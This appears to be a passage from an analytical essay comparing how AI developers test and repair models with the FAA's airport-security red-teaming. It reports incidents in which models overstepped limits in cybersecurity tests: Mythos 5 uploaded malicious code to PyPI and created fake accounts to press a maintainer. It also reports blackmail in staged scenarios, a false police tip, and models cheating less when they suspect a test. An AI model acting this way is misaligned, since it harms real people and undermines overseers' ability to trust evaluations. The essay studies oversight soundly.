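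Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a report on this incident and others, including some in which its models had exploited flaws in outside servers. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", and said it was changing its training. The condition for restoring access amounts to a retest, which the FAA's letters of correction did not require, but Anthropic will decide for itself when its monitoring is good enough.

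### Attacks on real systems during tests

Anthropic's models had caused more serious trouble earlier that year. At the end of July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions described a simulation with no internet connection. Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents the company found came from tests built by the same partner.

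Anthropic then added an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also had software read transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models. The software found several faulty set-ups that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Searching for the same fault in other places was sensible, and the FAA could have done it after any failed checkpoint. But this search would probably have missed the false police tip, which came from a released model working on live websites.

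AISI had an incident of its own in July. Its testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI said nobody came to harm.

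AISI published an incident report on 4 August, tightened the security of its tests and stopped enabling internet access by default. It also investigated why the model had behaved this way. Its researchers could rebuild the exercise and rerun it with small changes, which gave them a better way to find a cause than the Red Team had at Frankfurt.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned on bad grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited a transcript from the earlier incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked.

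These experiments make it harder to dismiss the attacks as a side effect of testing. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to treat its situation as a simulation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the hacking, but the false police tip came from a task that sounded harmless.

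### Checking a repair

A developer can retest a model much more easily than the FAA could retest an airport, because it can repeat the same task as often as it likes. But a small number of runs leaves a lot of doubt. If a corrected model behaved well in all 43 runs of AISI's exercise, the formula used for the Frankfurt tests would give a 95 percent upper bound of 6.7 percent on its rate of misbehaviour. After 3,000 clean runs the bound would be 0.1 percent, or 1,000 incidents in a million tasks. These figures assume independent runs, and even thousands of repetitions of one exercise are little evidence of how the model would behave in another.

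Anthropic has partly followed through on its blackmail finding. In 2025 its researchers reported that leading AI models, including its own, would sometimes blackmail people in staged scenarios. Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

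A model might learn to behave well in the original scenarios but not in others, and the same doubt applied to the training of Frankfurt's screeners. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog dealt with this partly by looking at different kinds of misbehaviour, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The post acknowledged the progress on blackmail, but a good score on the old scenarios could not have shown whether these other faults remained.

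### Models that recognise a test

Some airport screeners knew FAA inspectors by sight, and in 1999 the Red Team's manager ordered advance notice of CTX tests. AI testers face a similar problem when a model suspects it is being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings AISI published in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

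A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing so or acting differently. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The investigation of the CTX tests left much the same question unanswered.

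A developer can measure the effect by giving identical copies of a model the same task with and without notice, which the FAA could never have done. An independent researcher ran this experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 percent of runs without notice, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by describing the task as part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one rather artificial task, with a prompt change that earlier work had suggested would be revealing.

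Let *a* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it suspects a test, *b* the rate when it does not, and *w* the share of test runs in which it is suspicious. Testers will then observe a rate of

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

With *a* at 7 percent, *b* at 34 percent and *w* at 96 percent, they would see misbehaviour in about 8 percent of runs, although the model would misbehave at about four times that rate when it suspected nothing. They would also need about 25 runs to get one in which the model was unsuspicious. This example is pessimistic because it combines figures from two different tests and assumes that a model changes its behaviour whenever it thinks it might be in a test.

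Advance notice of the FAA's tests differs in two ways from a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A manager could end the notices with one email, but a model can pick up clues from the task itself, so testers have to find and remove those clues. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, whereas a screener who knew about a test had good reason to be more careful. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it took them for simulations.

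This uncertainty affects retests too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the experiments that followed AISI's incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. The improvement would count as a repair only if better training caused it.

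### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also have to be able to pass on bad news. On 9 October 2026, eleven days after confirming the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, but he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

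Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator about a real risk. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it. The company's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it acted on some unwelcome findings, but that is weak evidence about these dismissals.

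The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company's account is correct, because colleagues who cannot see the evidence may decide it is safer to say less. Dzakovic had similarly lost a witness who feared retaliation.

### Who can compel a repair

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to fix a fault. Anthropic and OpenAI have written frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and what protections a model needs. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cybersecurity capability and said it had delayed parts of the model's development while it tested additional safeguards.

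Outside reviewers can add pressure, though often on the developer's terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of the risks from its models. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they worked only from the company's own report. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

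The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are voluntary, so an auditor who finds an uncorrected fault may be able to do little more than report it.

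State law compels developers to some extent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. That is about 90 times the FAA's maximum fine for a missed test object, but still small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Because the developer writes the framework, its model could do badly in a realistic test while the company complied with the law, much as nuclear plants could follow their security plans and still lose to a mock attacker.

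The act also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Red Team agents had no right to such updates and usually heard nothing after they reported a failure.

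### Differences from the FAA

AI developers have much more control over repairs than the FAA, which depended on the airlines and their contractors. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra on its own authority, and Anthropic could cut off internet access for its own tests. A correction also lasts as long as the model does, because there are no new recruits to teach. But developers release new models every few months, and each one needs testing for the old faults.

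The same control creates a conflict of interest, because the developer that judges whether a fault is serious also loses sales if it delays a release. The FAA had its own reasons to be lenient with the airlines, but it was a separate organisation and did not sell tickets.

Outsiders can also check more of the evidence about AI. The FAA kept its detection rates secret, whereas Anthropic and AISI have published counts of bad runs and their explanations for them, and Anthropic released one full transcript for other researchers to analyse. But developers still choose much of what they disclose, so outsiders cannot tell from published cases what share of red-team findings lead to repairs. GAO could report that the TSA had acted on 25 of 43 recommendations because it had seen all 43. An auditor would need an AI developer's complete list of findings, including unpublished ones, with the repair and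 retest result for each, to do the same.
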